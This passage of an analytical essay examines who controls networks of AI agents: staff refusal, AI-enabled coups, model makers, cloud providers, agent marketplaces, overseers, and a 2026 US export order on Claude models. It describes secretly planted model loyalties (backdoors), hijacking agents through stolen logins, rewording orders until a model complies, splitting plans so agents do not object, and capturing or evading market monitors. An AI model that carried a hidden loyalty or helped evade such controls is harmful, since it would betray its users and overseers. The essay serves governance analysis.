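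Like a ministry's field managers, they have discretion that head office can withdraw, so they do not count as 120 controllers. But head office is a group of people, and Aghion and Tirole remark that the chain of formal authority in a company often works poorly. Shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate it, and the executives often approve whatever the divisions propose.

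In a network of agents, who is in control may depend on who holds a login. Reid and colleagues point out that an agent tends to assume that someone has authorised the requests it receives from other agents. If the agents in Network A behave this way, whoever can write instructions for the main orchestrator can direct the rest, whether that person is the chief executive, an engineer or an intruder. Someone who stole the login would in practice replace the existing principal, so the network would still have only one.

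### How staff limit their leaders

Herbert Simon, whom Aghion and Tirole quote, argued in 1951 that a worker obeys a boss only within an "area of acceptance". An accountant may agree to work all weekend on a report but refuse to falsify it. A boss who wants it falsified has to find someone with a larger area of acceptance, and the accountant who refused now knows about the plan.

This limit is stronger when a project needs many people. *Extreme power concentration*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. Leaders of such projects have to convince their staff that the work is good, or at least acceptable.

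A plan is also harder to keep secret when more people know about it. If each person who knows has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking it, independently of the others, the chance that nobody leaks is 99 per cent with ten people and 37 per cent with a thousand. With ten people and 12,000 agents, the chance would still be 99 per cent if the agents never leaked.

Staff can also leave. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless he returned, and he was back within five days. The episode shows how much power staff can have, but they used it to save a leader from the board that was supposed to supervise him. The Korean forum post reports that, more recently, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support international work on ways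 to control the pace of automated AI development. A petition is much weaker than a threat to leave because an employer can ignore it.

The need to persuade people has never been a reliable limit. The Manhattan Project is an awkward example of that need, because most of its workers didn't know they were helping to build an atomic bomb. A leader who divides a task into innocent-looking parts can get help from people who would have refused to help with the whole task. Some coups have also needed few supporters. 80,000 Hours notes that a few battalions have occasionally seized power, though even they had to persuade other forces not to intervene.

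### Loyal agents in place of staff

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025) that advanced AI could remove the need for human support to stage a coup. They focus mainly on attempts to seize a state, but they say the heads of AI companies might attempt this, and much of their reasoning also applies to power within a firm. They identify three risk factors: singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access.

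AI systems with a singular loyalty obey one leader, whatever the law or the institution's own rules require. A president who orders soldiers to close a parliament has to worry that they will refuse. Replacing the soldiers with machines built to obey the president would remove that worry. Stead and Hobbs extend the point to companies in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. Heads of state have relied on generals, intelligence services and senior officials, and heads of companies on boards and senior executives. Loyal AI could let both kinds of leader do without them.

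An agent can be singularly loyal without any conspiracy. If it does whatever its account holder asks, except for requests its training leads it to refuse, it is already singularly loyal to the account holder. Most businesses would call this good service, but it becomes dangerous when agents have replaced the people whose consent the leader used to need.

An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve its users while it advances someone else's aims. 80,000 Hours compares such systems to human spies and says they could pass the loyalty on to later systems. If the maker of the most popular model planted a secret loyalty to itself, up to 6,000 agents in Network A would have that maker as a second principal. The second premise would then be false, but the owner would not know that there was anyone to resist.

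The idea has worked in small models. In an experiment that Lamerton describes, researchers gave secret loyalties to four models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). In certain narrow circumstances, the models encouraged users to take extreme and harmful actions in favour of a particular politician. Auditors who can only question a model and read its answers would have difficulty finding such a loyalty. Monitoring the training data did reveal it, but the company that trains a model usually holds that data and is also the obvious suspect. The experiment did not establish whether a secret loyalty would be as easy to plant in a much larger model, or whether it would survive further training.

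Exclusive access means a few people can use capabilities that nobody else has, for example in hacking, persuasion, military planning or weapons development. 80,000 Hours points out that companies already use some models they have not released. If five executives had access to a much stronger model than their board, their staff or the government did, they might be able to outplan all of them. The board could still dismiss the executives but might not realize in time that it had a reason to.

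The argument moves from automating most jobs to automating every job in which a refusal would matter, without justifying that step. If agents do 99 of the 100 jobs that a plan requires, the person who does the last one can still block it. The strength of that check depends on how many other people could do the job and whether any of them would agree to do it. Even at AI companies, agents are still some way from replacing everyone. According to the forum post's headline, Claude leads 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development. That leaves a lot of work that still involves people, but it is a very large share for a technology that was completing short pieces of code a few years ago.

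### Remedies and outside audits

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that AI companies set and enforce rules against using their systems to seize power, audit the systems for secret loyalties, and keep security tight enough that nobody can tamper with them. The companies should also share their strongest capabilities with several parties, so that no small group has exclusive access. They recommend that governments define legitimate uses of AI in the military and the state, oversee the leading projects, and buy critical systems from several independent suppliers.

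Buying from several suppliers is the easiest of these to assess with Network A. A secret loyalty in its most popular model would reach at most 6,000 agents, while relying on a single supplier would expose all 12,000. The benefit depends on the suppliers being independent. Sharing capabilities adds risk, because each new party with access to a dangerous capability could misuse it or let someone steal it.

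Rules and audits must keep working even when the people they restrain want to weaken them. 80,000 Hours warns that power-seeking people in authority may remove safeguards that become inconvenient. An outside auditor helps only if it can see the evidence and tell others what it found. The evaluation organisation METR had extensive access when it examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to protect information that could speed up other AI developers.

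This was a fairly good arrangement by current standards. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, and it had the right to reveal whether they depended on redacted material. But readers have to trust METR's judgement on evidence they can't see, and METR had no power to stop anything at the company. Since September, Anthropic has planned to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access like that of its internal risk teams, to verify its safety practices and report incidents. That would make abuses harder to hide, which matters a good deal if someone else has the power to act on the reports. An auditor that can only report is not a controller under the definition used here.

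### Boards and the remaining staff

A company's board can usually dismiss the chief executive, but it may lack the information to use this formal authority well. The board is therefore a weaker counterexample to the third premise than it may seem. Aghion and Tirole observe that directors who first become involved when the annual report arrives usually have to approve it, because it is too late to investigate. A chief executive who manages through agents could produce more reports than a board could read.

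AI could also help the board. Directors with their own agents could search every contract and message in the company, which would raise E in the model and move real authority back towards them. This works only if the directors choose those agents and the agents can see the original records. If the chief executive supplies the agents, their summaries may tell the board only what the chief executive wants it to know.

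The board must also be able to carry out its decision. OpenAI's board had the right to dismiss Altman in 2023 but couldn't run the company without the staff. With an automated workforce, a board in the same position might have won if the agents took its instructions. If the agents recognised only the chief executive's login, the board might have lost without any employee taking sides. A firm could prepare for this by giving the board a separate way to suspend agents and by requiring two people to approve any change to who can instruct them. The board could then suspend the agents without the chief executive's consent, which would make it a controller in practice.

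When agents do most of a firm's work, each remaining employee may become more powerful for a time. If twenty engineers maintain Network A, losing five could cause serious trouble, whereas a firm with 12,000 employees would barely notice five departures. But a leader can choose twenty engineers for their loyalty and pay them $5 million each for a total of $100 million, while paying 12,000 employees the same amount each would cost $60 billion. Agents might also learn to do the engineers' work. A small staff is therefore a strong check on leaders only while its members are hard to replace and willing to act independently, and leaders have some influence over both.

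### Agents that refuse orders

Developers could also train agents to refuse unlawful orders. This is the most direct reply to the argument about AI workforces, since it would restore the limit that human staff used to provide. It could work better than human refusal in some respects. An agent has no job to lose, so it wouldn't go along with a crime to keep one, as an employee might. And because copies of one model behave alike, if one copy refused an order, thousands of others probably would too.

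The same uniformity makes the check fragile. Among a thousand employees, there is a fair chance that someone will object to a bad plan even if most do not. If one copy of a model accepts the plan, the other 999 may well accept it too. A leader could also try many wordings of the order in private until one worked. This is hard to do with people because they remember earlier attempts and talk to each other. An orchestrator could also split the plan so that no agent saw enough of it to object, much as the Manhattan Project divided work among its workers.

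Deciding what counts as unlawful is harder still. Falsifying accounts is a clear case, but many abuses of power begin with orders that are arguably legal. Agents would be useless to their owner if they refused every doubtful order, but they would stop very little if a lawyer's letter were enough to make them accept one. Somebody has to decide which orders the agents should refuse, and whoever does so has power over everything the agents do.

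Human employees partly decide for themselves which orders they will accept. Aghion and Tirole suggest that contracts or the law should protect employees from having to carry out policies they find offensive, such as covering up a scandal or polluting a river. Whoever shapes an AI agent's model decides which orders the agent will accept. If the firm trains its own model, it can remove a refusal by retraining it, so the refusal restrains employees and thieves who misuse the agents but not the firm's leader. It would also restrain the leader if changing the model required the consent of someone the leader couldn't dismiss, such as a regulator.

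The owner of Network A can't retrain its models in this way, because they belong to three other companies. The models' refusals limit the owner, but it can send a task that one model refuses to either of the others, so for any order that a single model can carry out, only the most permissive model's limits matter. If all three companies agreed to refuse the same orders, they would together decide what the owner's 12,000 agents would not do, unless it switched to other suppliers.

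## Many owners who depend on one model maker, cloud or marketplace

None of the 120 owners in Network B can give orders to another, but none of them trains its own model or owns the machines that its agents run on. Suppose that they also all find customers through one marketplace, which lists their 12,000 agents and ranks them for buyers. The model maker, the cloud company and the marketplace can each interfere with agents that belong to somebody else. A supplier's power over an owner depends largely on how fast the owner could replace it. An owner who would need six months to switch may have to give in to threats, most of which it could ignore if it could switch by tomorrow.

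### Model makers

A model maker's main power is over the model itself. Training determines how the model behaves when an owner's instructions leave something open, such as which sources it relies on or how readily it refuses a request. An owner can override some of these defaults, though rarely all, and may not know that a particular default exists.

A maker that runs its own product can also edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before every conversation, in minutes and without retraining the model. At about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone made an unauthorised change to the prompt of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, according to the company's account in Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025). The change affected the version that replies to posts on the social network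 X, which then kept bringing up South African racial politics and "white genocide". xAI blamed an employee and said the change had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", as quoted in The Star's *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus...* (2025). The company had also blamed an employee in February, after Grok briefly censored sources that accused Musk and President Trump of spreading misinformation.

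Kachwala (2025), in *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments*, reported that xAI would respond by publishing Grok's system prompts, so that the public could comment on every change, and by having a team watch for bad answers around the clock. Publishing the prompts is a check on secret edits, provided the published prompt is the one in use, but it is no check on changes made in training. People noticed the May edit because the answers were plainly out of place. An instruction to favour one bank's research in financial reports would have been much harder to notice.

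A firm that builds agents on a rented model usually writes its own system prompt, so the owners in Network B are less exposed to this kind of edit than chatbot users are. They are still fully exposed to losing the model.

Windsurf, a coding tool that lets programmers choose among models from several makers, lost most of its supply of Claude models in June 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) quotes Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan as saying it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", which reportedly planned to buy Windsurf. Kaplan also cited a shortage of computing power.

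Windsurf had less than a week's notice, according to Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025). Cognition bought Windsurf that July, after OpenAI's plan to buy it fell through. Windsurf bought some capacity from other companies that host Claude, but not enough to meet demand immediately. It limited the affected models to paying users and free users with their own Anthropic accounts, and cut the price of a rival model from Google by a quarter. By 16 July, its paying users had direct access to Claude again, in a newer version.

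The cut-off lasted about six weeks and hurt Windsurf without stopping it. Windsurf already offered other makers' models, and other hosts could still sell it some access to Claude. OpenAI, which was considering buying Windsurf, could see that the company would be worth less without Claude. A supplier was therefore in a position to influence who owned its customer, though it is unclear whether this affected the outcome of the sale.

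Three months later, on 4 September 2025, Anthropic barred companies controlled through ownership from places where it doesn't sell, such as China, wherever those companies operate. The ban, set out in Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), includes any firm more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in such places. A subsidiary in Singapore could therefore lose access solely because its parent is in Beijing. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel such firms to share data or help intelligence services, whatever their managers want. It also feared that they would use Claude's output to train competing models.

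The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*, citing the Financial Times, noted that the rule might affect firms including ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) reported that the revenue at stake was in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Barnett's comparison of a rented model with a rented server assumed that the supplier would want to keep its revenue, but Anthropic gave up a good deal of revenue for reasons that had little to do with money.

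Model makers can also ration access without ending it. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, reported that Anthropic had banned some companies' accounts without warning and seemed to have made its coding agent worse without announcing it. One subscriber on a $20 monthly plan lost the coding agent within days of signing up. Gergely asked whether a shortage of capacity was the cause. An unannounced loss of quality is harder to recognize than a ban, because the owner may mistake it for a problem in their instructions and spend weeks adjusting them.

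### Cloud providers

A cloud provider can stop agents by suspending an account, or slow them down by giving scarce machines to other customers.

On 6 August 2025, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store recordings of phone calls from mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft opened a review nine days later. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services because Microsoft's terms of service prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. He also wrote that "we decide what products and services to offer to our customers".

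The effect was smaller than the announcement suggests. *Israel/OPT* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) reported that the unit, known as Unit 8200, appeared to have moved the data out of Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands within days of the August article, some six weeks before Microsoft acted. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. The rest of the Israeli military kept its contracts with Microsoft. At least for storage, a customer with early warning and another supplier could apparently move its data with little trouble before Microsoft cut it off.

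Microsoft also found out late. It doesn't read customers' content in such investigations, so it examined its own bills, documents and messages, and Smith thanked The Guardian for information the company could not have obtained itself. Similarly, a provider in Network B that respects its customers' privacy can switch off 7,200 agents but may know very little about what they are doing.

Rationing matters more when machines are scarce, as they are now. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expected demand for AI on the company's cloud to exceed capacity through 2027, according to a headline linked in *AWS Vs. Microsoft Vs. Google Cloud Earnings Q2 2026 Face-Off* (Haranas, 2026). In a shortage, a provider that refuses one customer can sell the same machines to another, so it loses almost no revenue. The refused customer may find the other providers full.

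### Market shares

No cloud provider has a majority of the market. Companies worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 55 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026).

| Provider | Share, Q3 2025 | Share, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 29% | 26% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 19% |
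| Google | 13% | 16% |
| Oracle | 3% | 4% |
| Alibaba | 4% | 4% |

SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had 3 per cent, and Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce had 2 per cent each. The three leaders together had about 61 per cent, which reversed a slow increase. Their combined share rose from 61 per cent in 2023 to 62 per cent in 2024 and 63 per cent in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025).

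These shares cover every kind of cloud service, and the market for AI computing alone may be different. Still, the real cloud market is less concentrated than Network B, where two providers host everything. The arrival of Anthropic and SpaceX on the list, however, points toward more concentrated control, because a company that both makes a model and runs the machines has two kinds of power over the same customer.

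Figures for model makers are harder to get. The French competition authority issued an opinion on AI agents in 2026, and PPC Land's *France flags lock-in risk* reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together hold 84 per cent of agents. Their share of spending or of work done may be quite different. Analysts have used payment records to estimate spending because OpenAI and Anthropic had not published accounts. *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, August 2026) describes data from Ramp, a company credit card provider, that showed OpenAI winning back American business customers from Anthropic. Ramp's clients may not be typical of all firms.

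Three companies have most of the agents, but customers move among them, so each company has less control over its customers than the joint share of 84 per cent suggests. If the three adopted the same rule, the joint share would be the better measure of their control.

### What a cut-off costs

The cost of losing a supplier can be estimated for one owner of 100 agents. Say that the agents together earn p dollars a day after running costs, that moving them to another supplier takes T days and M dollars of engineering, and that the supplier gives n days' notice. If the owner starts moving as soon as it gets the notice, and the agents earn nothing between the cut-off and the end of the move, the loss is

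p × (T − n) + M

as long as T is greater than n. If there is enough notice to finish the move in time, the loss is only M.

In this invented example, two owners each earn $5,000 a day. The first has already tested its agents on a second model, so it can switch in a day for $2,000. The second has tuned its agents to one model for years, stores its data with the same supplier and needs its clients' approval for any change, so switching would take 182 days and $200,000.

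| | Moves in 1 day | Moves in 182 days |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | $7,000 | $1,110,000 |
| 6 days' notice | $2,000 | $1,080,000 |
| 182 days' notice | $2,000 | $200,000 |

A week's notice like Windsurf's would save the first owner from losing any income but barely help the second, for whom six months' notice would be worth over $900,000. The second owner's losses are probably larger than the table shows, since clients who go elsewhere for half a year may not come back.

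These sums also show how much a supplier can demand of each owner. Suppose a cloud provider threatens to take away each owner's machines without notice unless the owner drops a client worth $300,000 to it. The first owner would lose $7,000 by refusing, so it would keep the client. The second would lose $1.11 million, so it would drop the client if it believed the threat. The threat is credible during a shortage, because carrying it out would cost the provider very little.

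Preparing for a move is a kind of insurance. If the second owner spends $40,000 a year keeping its agents ready to run elsewhere, and this saves $1,103,000 each time it is suddenly cut off, the preparation pays for itself once the yearly chance of a cut-off exceeds about 3.6 per cent. Chin and colleagues would say such an owner has more "requisite variety", the capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way of its goals.

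But an owner can move in a day only if most of the others stay put. If the maker of Network B's most popular model withdrew it from everybody, 6,000 agents would need a new model. The other two makers together serve 6,000 agents, so they would have to double their capacity. If they had 10 per cent spare capacity, they could take 600 agents at once, and the other 5,400 would have to wait, however well their owners had prepared. A supplier of that size therefore has more power over its customers as a group than the table suggests it has over any one of them.

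### What loosens a supplier's hold

Rivals of similar quality help these owners most, because without them the owners have nothing to switch to. INET's *Neural Network Effects*, an economic analysis based on the market in October 2024, counted 14 companies with models better than the original GPT-4 of March 2023. Competition had pushed prices so low that the leading laboratories barely covered their variable costs. But it also warned that a few firms could come to dominate the market. Training a leading model has a huge fixed cost, which favours whoever has the most customers. People also get used to one system. And a laboratory might use its best AI to build the next one, pulling further ahead each time. This last possibility was speculative in 2024, but it is much less so now that agents do a sizeable part of the leading laboratories' research.

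The rivals also have to be good enough at the owner's task, because a choice of fourteen makers is of little use to an owner whose agents work properly with only one.

Low switching costs matter for the whole economy as well as for the owner. According to an OECD policy brief, the productivity gains people expect from AI depend on whether users can switch cheaply to the best product. An owner can reduce some of the cost, for example by keeping its data in a format that other suppliers can read, but much of it is outside the owner's control because suppliers gain from making it hard to leave.

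Contracts can fix the length of notice, which matters a lot to an owner that is slow to act. They can also list the grounds on which a supplier may end service, but they usually give the supplier the grounds it needs. Microsoft relied on its standard terms when it disabled the Israeli unit's services. A court can award damages for a breach, but that may take longer than 182 days.

Regulation so far covers clouds better than models. The European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA) places duties on "gatekeepers", very large platforms that stand between businesses and their customers. *Is the DMA ready for agentic AI?* explains that the law's list of core platform services includes cloud services but not AI foundation models, the large general models behind most agents. It judges this sufficient in the current market. A gatekeeper that runs an operating system must let users uninstall most pre-installed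 agents and must give outside agents the same access to a device's features as its own agents. These duties help a maker of personal agents get onto a phone, but they would not have helped Windsurf. Göhsl (2025), in *Future proofing the DMA for Agentic AI*, doubts whether the law even applies to agents, because their business models are so different from those of existing platforms.

*AI Neutrality (2026)* proposes a neutrality rule to fill the gap in the United States. It points to the conflict of interest of a company that sells its model to other firms and also sells applications that compete with theirs. Under this proposal, the company would have to serve all those firms neutrally, much as Tim Wu proposed in 2003 that broadband providers should treat all internet traffic. Refusing to supply a customer because a rival wants to buy that customer looks like the conduct such a rule would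 forbid. But Anthropic also gave a shortage of computers as a reason, and someone would have to decide whether that was the true one. A neutrality rule takes discretion from the supplier and gives part of it to a regulator, which is an improvement if the regulator is harder for any one interest to control.

### Personal agents as gatekeepers

Marketplaces decide who may enter, how to identify participants and where to rank them. Existing marketplaces have begun to apply such rules to agents. FitzGerald (2026) reported in *The Corner Newsletter* in January that Amazon had sued the AI company Perplexity to keep its shopping agents from "intruding" on Amazon's site. By November, Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*, were listing United Airlines and eBay among the companies moving to block agents. A blocked agent can still search, write and calculate, but it can't buy a shirt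 on the site that blocks it. If most shirts are sold there, the agent is much less useful to its owner.

An AI agent could become a gatekeeper too. On 20 November, *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) summarised a report making this case by the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all released personal agents for consumers since the middle of 2026. Each company hopes that people will use a single assistant to shop, book holidays, read news and deal with the government. Whoever runs that assistant would stand between the user and everyone who wants to reach them.

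Colville expects a dominant provider to abuse this position. It could charge sellers high commissions and steer users towards its partners. With so much personal data, it could also work out the most each person would pay and set prices to match. It could influence what people know about politics, because they increasingly get their news from assistants, and it might even coerce them by refusing service.

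Colville accepts that the danger is much smaller where users can easily change agents. The argument therefore depends on changing being hard, and Colville argues that it would be because several of these companies already own the products an agent has to work with. Google's assistant can draw on 29 Google products, including Gmail, Maps and Android, and Microsoft's can draw on 18 of its own. A newcomer with a better agent may have no comparable access to a user's email and calendar.

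Commissions can lead an agent to work for someone other than its owner. If two equally good kettles cost $40 each, and one seller pays the agent's provider $6 while the other pays $2, the provider has a reason to recommend the first. The recommendation looks fair to the user, who loses nothing this time. But the second seller will probably have to offer $6 as well, and kettles will eventually cost more. Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, about a report by Sally Hubbard, asks lawmakers to ensure either that agents work for their users or that users know when they don't. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents (2025)* proposes "agent advocates" that users control, as an alternative to agents that platform companies run.

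The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) had already argued for a more optimistic view. It sees intense rivalry among assistants, with new models arriving quickly and companies still racing to have the best one. Assistants may also displace search engines and other existing gateways, which would weaken some of the companies Colville fears. ICLE's *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries* adds that gatekeeper laws written without AI in mind may soon be out of date, though it grants that the older worries about incumbent platforms remain important.

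Both sides may be right, because companies often compete hardest for customers they expect to keep. There could be fierce competition in 2026 and lock-in by 2030. A good test of lock-in would be whether a user can move an assistant's memory, permissions and saved payment details to a competitor in an afternoon. The French authority also addresses this shift from competing chatbots to something closer to a gateway. Its opinion is advisory, and it accuses no company of breaking the law. On present evidence, ICLE describes the market more accurately, though Colville gives the better account of what could go wrong with it.

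Gatekeepers may also restrain each other. Amazon's lawsuit limits what any maker of shopping agents can do, but a popular agent that sent its users to other marketplaces would reduce Amazon's power. Users benefit from this rivalry only if they can stop using both Amazon and the agent.

### The market that DeepMind researchers propose

Tomašev and colleagues think that, for safety, an economy of agents needs a purpose-built market with strong rules. They worry that agents may collude or set off a chain of failures, and that general intelligence could emerge among them unnoticed. The rules would also give the market's operator more power than any supplier in Network B now has.

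Every agent would have a permanent cryptographic identity, a code that nobody could forge, listed in a central directory. An agent could enter the market only if this identity was linked to its owner's verified legal identity. If one agent created another, the new agent would be linked to the same owner. The market would record each agent's actions in a ledger that nobody could alter without detection.

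If an agent broke trust, the market could revoke its credentials and freeze its deposit. Automatic "circuit breakers", named after the rules that halt stock exchanges in a crash, would respond to warning signs such as a sudden jump in transactions or one group of agents taking most of the computing power. A mild response would raise fees or slow down particular agents. The most severe would pause all non-essential activity across the system until the overseers had worked out what was happening and, if necessary, contained it.

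Tomašev and colleagues would also limit how much power or computing any single agent, orchestrator, owner or group of agents could gather within the market. They suggest taxes on excessive accumulation and extra inspections for anyone who seems to seek power.

The directory would be very useful for finding out who is in control. An observer of Network B could see that its 12,000 agents have 120 owners, and if one company secretly bought half of them, it would have to lie about its legal identity to hide the purchase. Such a directory would have shown the number of owners on Moltbook from the start, whereas people learned it only because researchers found it in a faulty database.

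The limits on size are less suited to this problem. In Network B, each owner has 100 agents, or 0.8 per cent of the total, so a cap of, say, 5 per cent per owner would affect nobody. The maker of the most popular model would still supply it to half the agents. Tomašev and colleagues want monitors to track dependencies and critical points in the network, which could reveal this. But the limits apply to those who hold or direct agents, and would need to cover suppliers as well.

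The greater difficulty is that a market designed to prevent dangerous concentrations of power would, by design, have a powerful operator. The operator could shut any of the 12,000 agents out of the market by revoking its credentials, and could stop nearly all trade among them by ordering a pause. No model maker or cloud provider in Network B has that reach. The operator would not set tasks or train models, but it could influence both by deciding what an agent must do to qualify for entry.

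Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their framework needs "some degree of centralised enforcement infrastructure", and they warn that powerful people, or a patchwork AGI itself, might capture it. The captor could then disable, bypass or weaponise the safeguards. They call for ways to keep the governors "accountable and incorruptible" but don't describe any in detail.

An operator paid by ten owners could abuse the circuit breakers by pausing the market during a busy week and classifying those owners' agents as essential. The other 110 owners would find it difficult to prove abuse, because Tomašev and colleagues want the exact triggers to be secret so that agents can't stay just below them. Letting an outside auditor see the triggers in confidence would help, but it would add another person who might leak them.

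### Shared protocols

Agents from different makers can work together only if they share protocols, which are agreed formats for requests and replies. Two especially prominent ones are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025 to let agents exchange tasks. Both companies have since handed their protocols to foundations with many corporate members, so neither company can change the rules alone.

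Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) argue in *Protocols and Power* that open protocols keep AI markets "healthy", meaning interoperable, decentralised and transparent. Owners benefit mainly because switching becomes easier. If an agent reaches its tools through MCP, its owner can replace the model without rebuilding every connection, which might cut the slow owner's 182 days considerably.

Moure and colleagues add that a protocol helps only if the large platforms keep their interfaces open to authorised agents, for both reading and writing. An agent needs permission to read a user's messages on Gmail or Slack, and permission to write before it can send an email or add a meeting to a calendar. A company can adopt a protocol and still refuse both. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity is about permission, so a common format would not settle it.

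Protocols are only a partial answer to capture. They make it easier to set up a second marketplace, since agents would already be able to use it, but they can't make a captured directory restore an owner's credentials. A protocol's stewards have only modest power, because anyone may copy an open specification and continue without them. As with email, the largest companies have more influence in practice, since a new version that they ignore won't be widely adopted.

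### Several overseers

Tomašev and colleagues also want several independent bodies with authority to investigate the market and intervene. This could be much better protection, depending on how the bodies share the power to intervene.

Suppose each of five overseers has a 10 per cent chance of falling under somebody's control, independently of the others. If any one of them can order a pause, the chance that at least one captured overseer could abuse that power is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single overseer. If a pause requires three of the five, the chance that captors have enough votes falls to just under 1 per cent. But three honest overseers must then agree in an emergency, and agents may do a lot of damage while the overseers confer. A reasonable compromise would let any one overseer stop the market for an hour and require three to continue the pause.

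The calculation assumes that the overseers are independent, so it fails if one government appoints them all or one company pays them. It also fails if they can vote but can't enforce the result. If the directory runs on one operator's computers, that operator can ignore the vote, and the five overseers are only advisers. To prevent this, the market's software would have to reject any pause or revocation without three valid signatures, and no single party could be able to replace that software.

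In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, Ruan (2026) tries to build such a separation into the technology. One branch would write the rules for each job, a second would carry it out within those rules, and a third would check the result before anyone could use it. A blockchain would enforce the boundaries, and overseers would sit in different institutions from those they oversee. Ruan's foundation is developing the blockchain and its token, so it has an interest in the design's success. The evidence is a worked example, on paper, of a cross-border financial settlement. Every branch would depend on the same blockchain, so whoever can change it would have the power to capture the system. Ruan concedes that more work is needed on when participants would accept the decisions of the body that votes on disputes.

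Having several markets would also protect owners, because they could leave one that somebody had captured. Tomašev and colleagues mention a version of this, in which licensed private auditors and insurers compete to provide oversight. But owners can leave an honest market just as easily, and an owner whose agent the overseers rightly stopped has the strongest reason to leave. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want all agent markets to meet the same basic safety standards, so that dangerous agents have no safe haven. Common standards don't require a single operator for every market, but if markets also honoured each other's bans, an owner shut out by a captured market would have nowhere else to trade.

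## Many firms under one state

An owner in Network B who quarrels with a model maker, a cloud provider or a marketplace can look for another, but every supplier in the network is under the same government. That government could stop all 12,000 agents by ordering the 120 owners to shut them down, but ordering just the three model makers or the two cloud providers to do so would have the same effect. Having few suppliers makes the state's power easier to use, and competition among the owners doesn't limit it.

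In June 2026 the US government sent a letter of this kind to Anthropic.

### The order of 12 June

The letter concerned two new Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They have the same underlying capabilities (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable has more safeguards and is for general use, while Anthropic offered Mythos only to a select group.

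The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5.21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern behind it.

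The concern was apparently a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. The administration said, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), that Amazon raised the problem and Anthropic failed to take it seriously. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it reviewed had turned up only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other companies' public models could also find. Bove adds, citing Politico, that Anthropic had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

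Export controls normally govern what American companies may send abroad. The Commerce Department can extend them with an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment going to China, usually to control sales to particular buyers. A letter covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented.

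The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation for items that might end up with military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

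An order about foreigners ended access for Americans because of the "deemed export" rule. Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* explains that under this rule, giving a foreign national access to a controlled item inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The order therefore applied to a Canadian engineer in Chicago as well as a customer in Toronto. Anthropic said it had hundreds of millions of users, and it had no quick way to check their nationality. If 100 million of them were foreign, a check that caught 99.9 per cent would still have let through 100,000. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone and left its older models running.

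### The terms of restoration

In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list, including their foreign staff, and to its own foreign employees. Bove puts the number at over 100, including federal agencies. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. Axios reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

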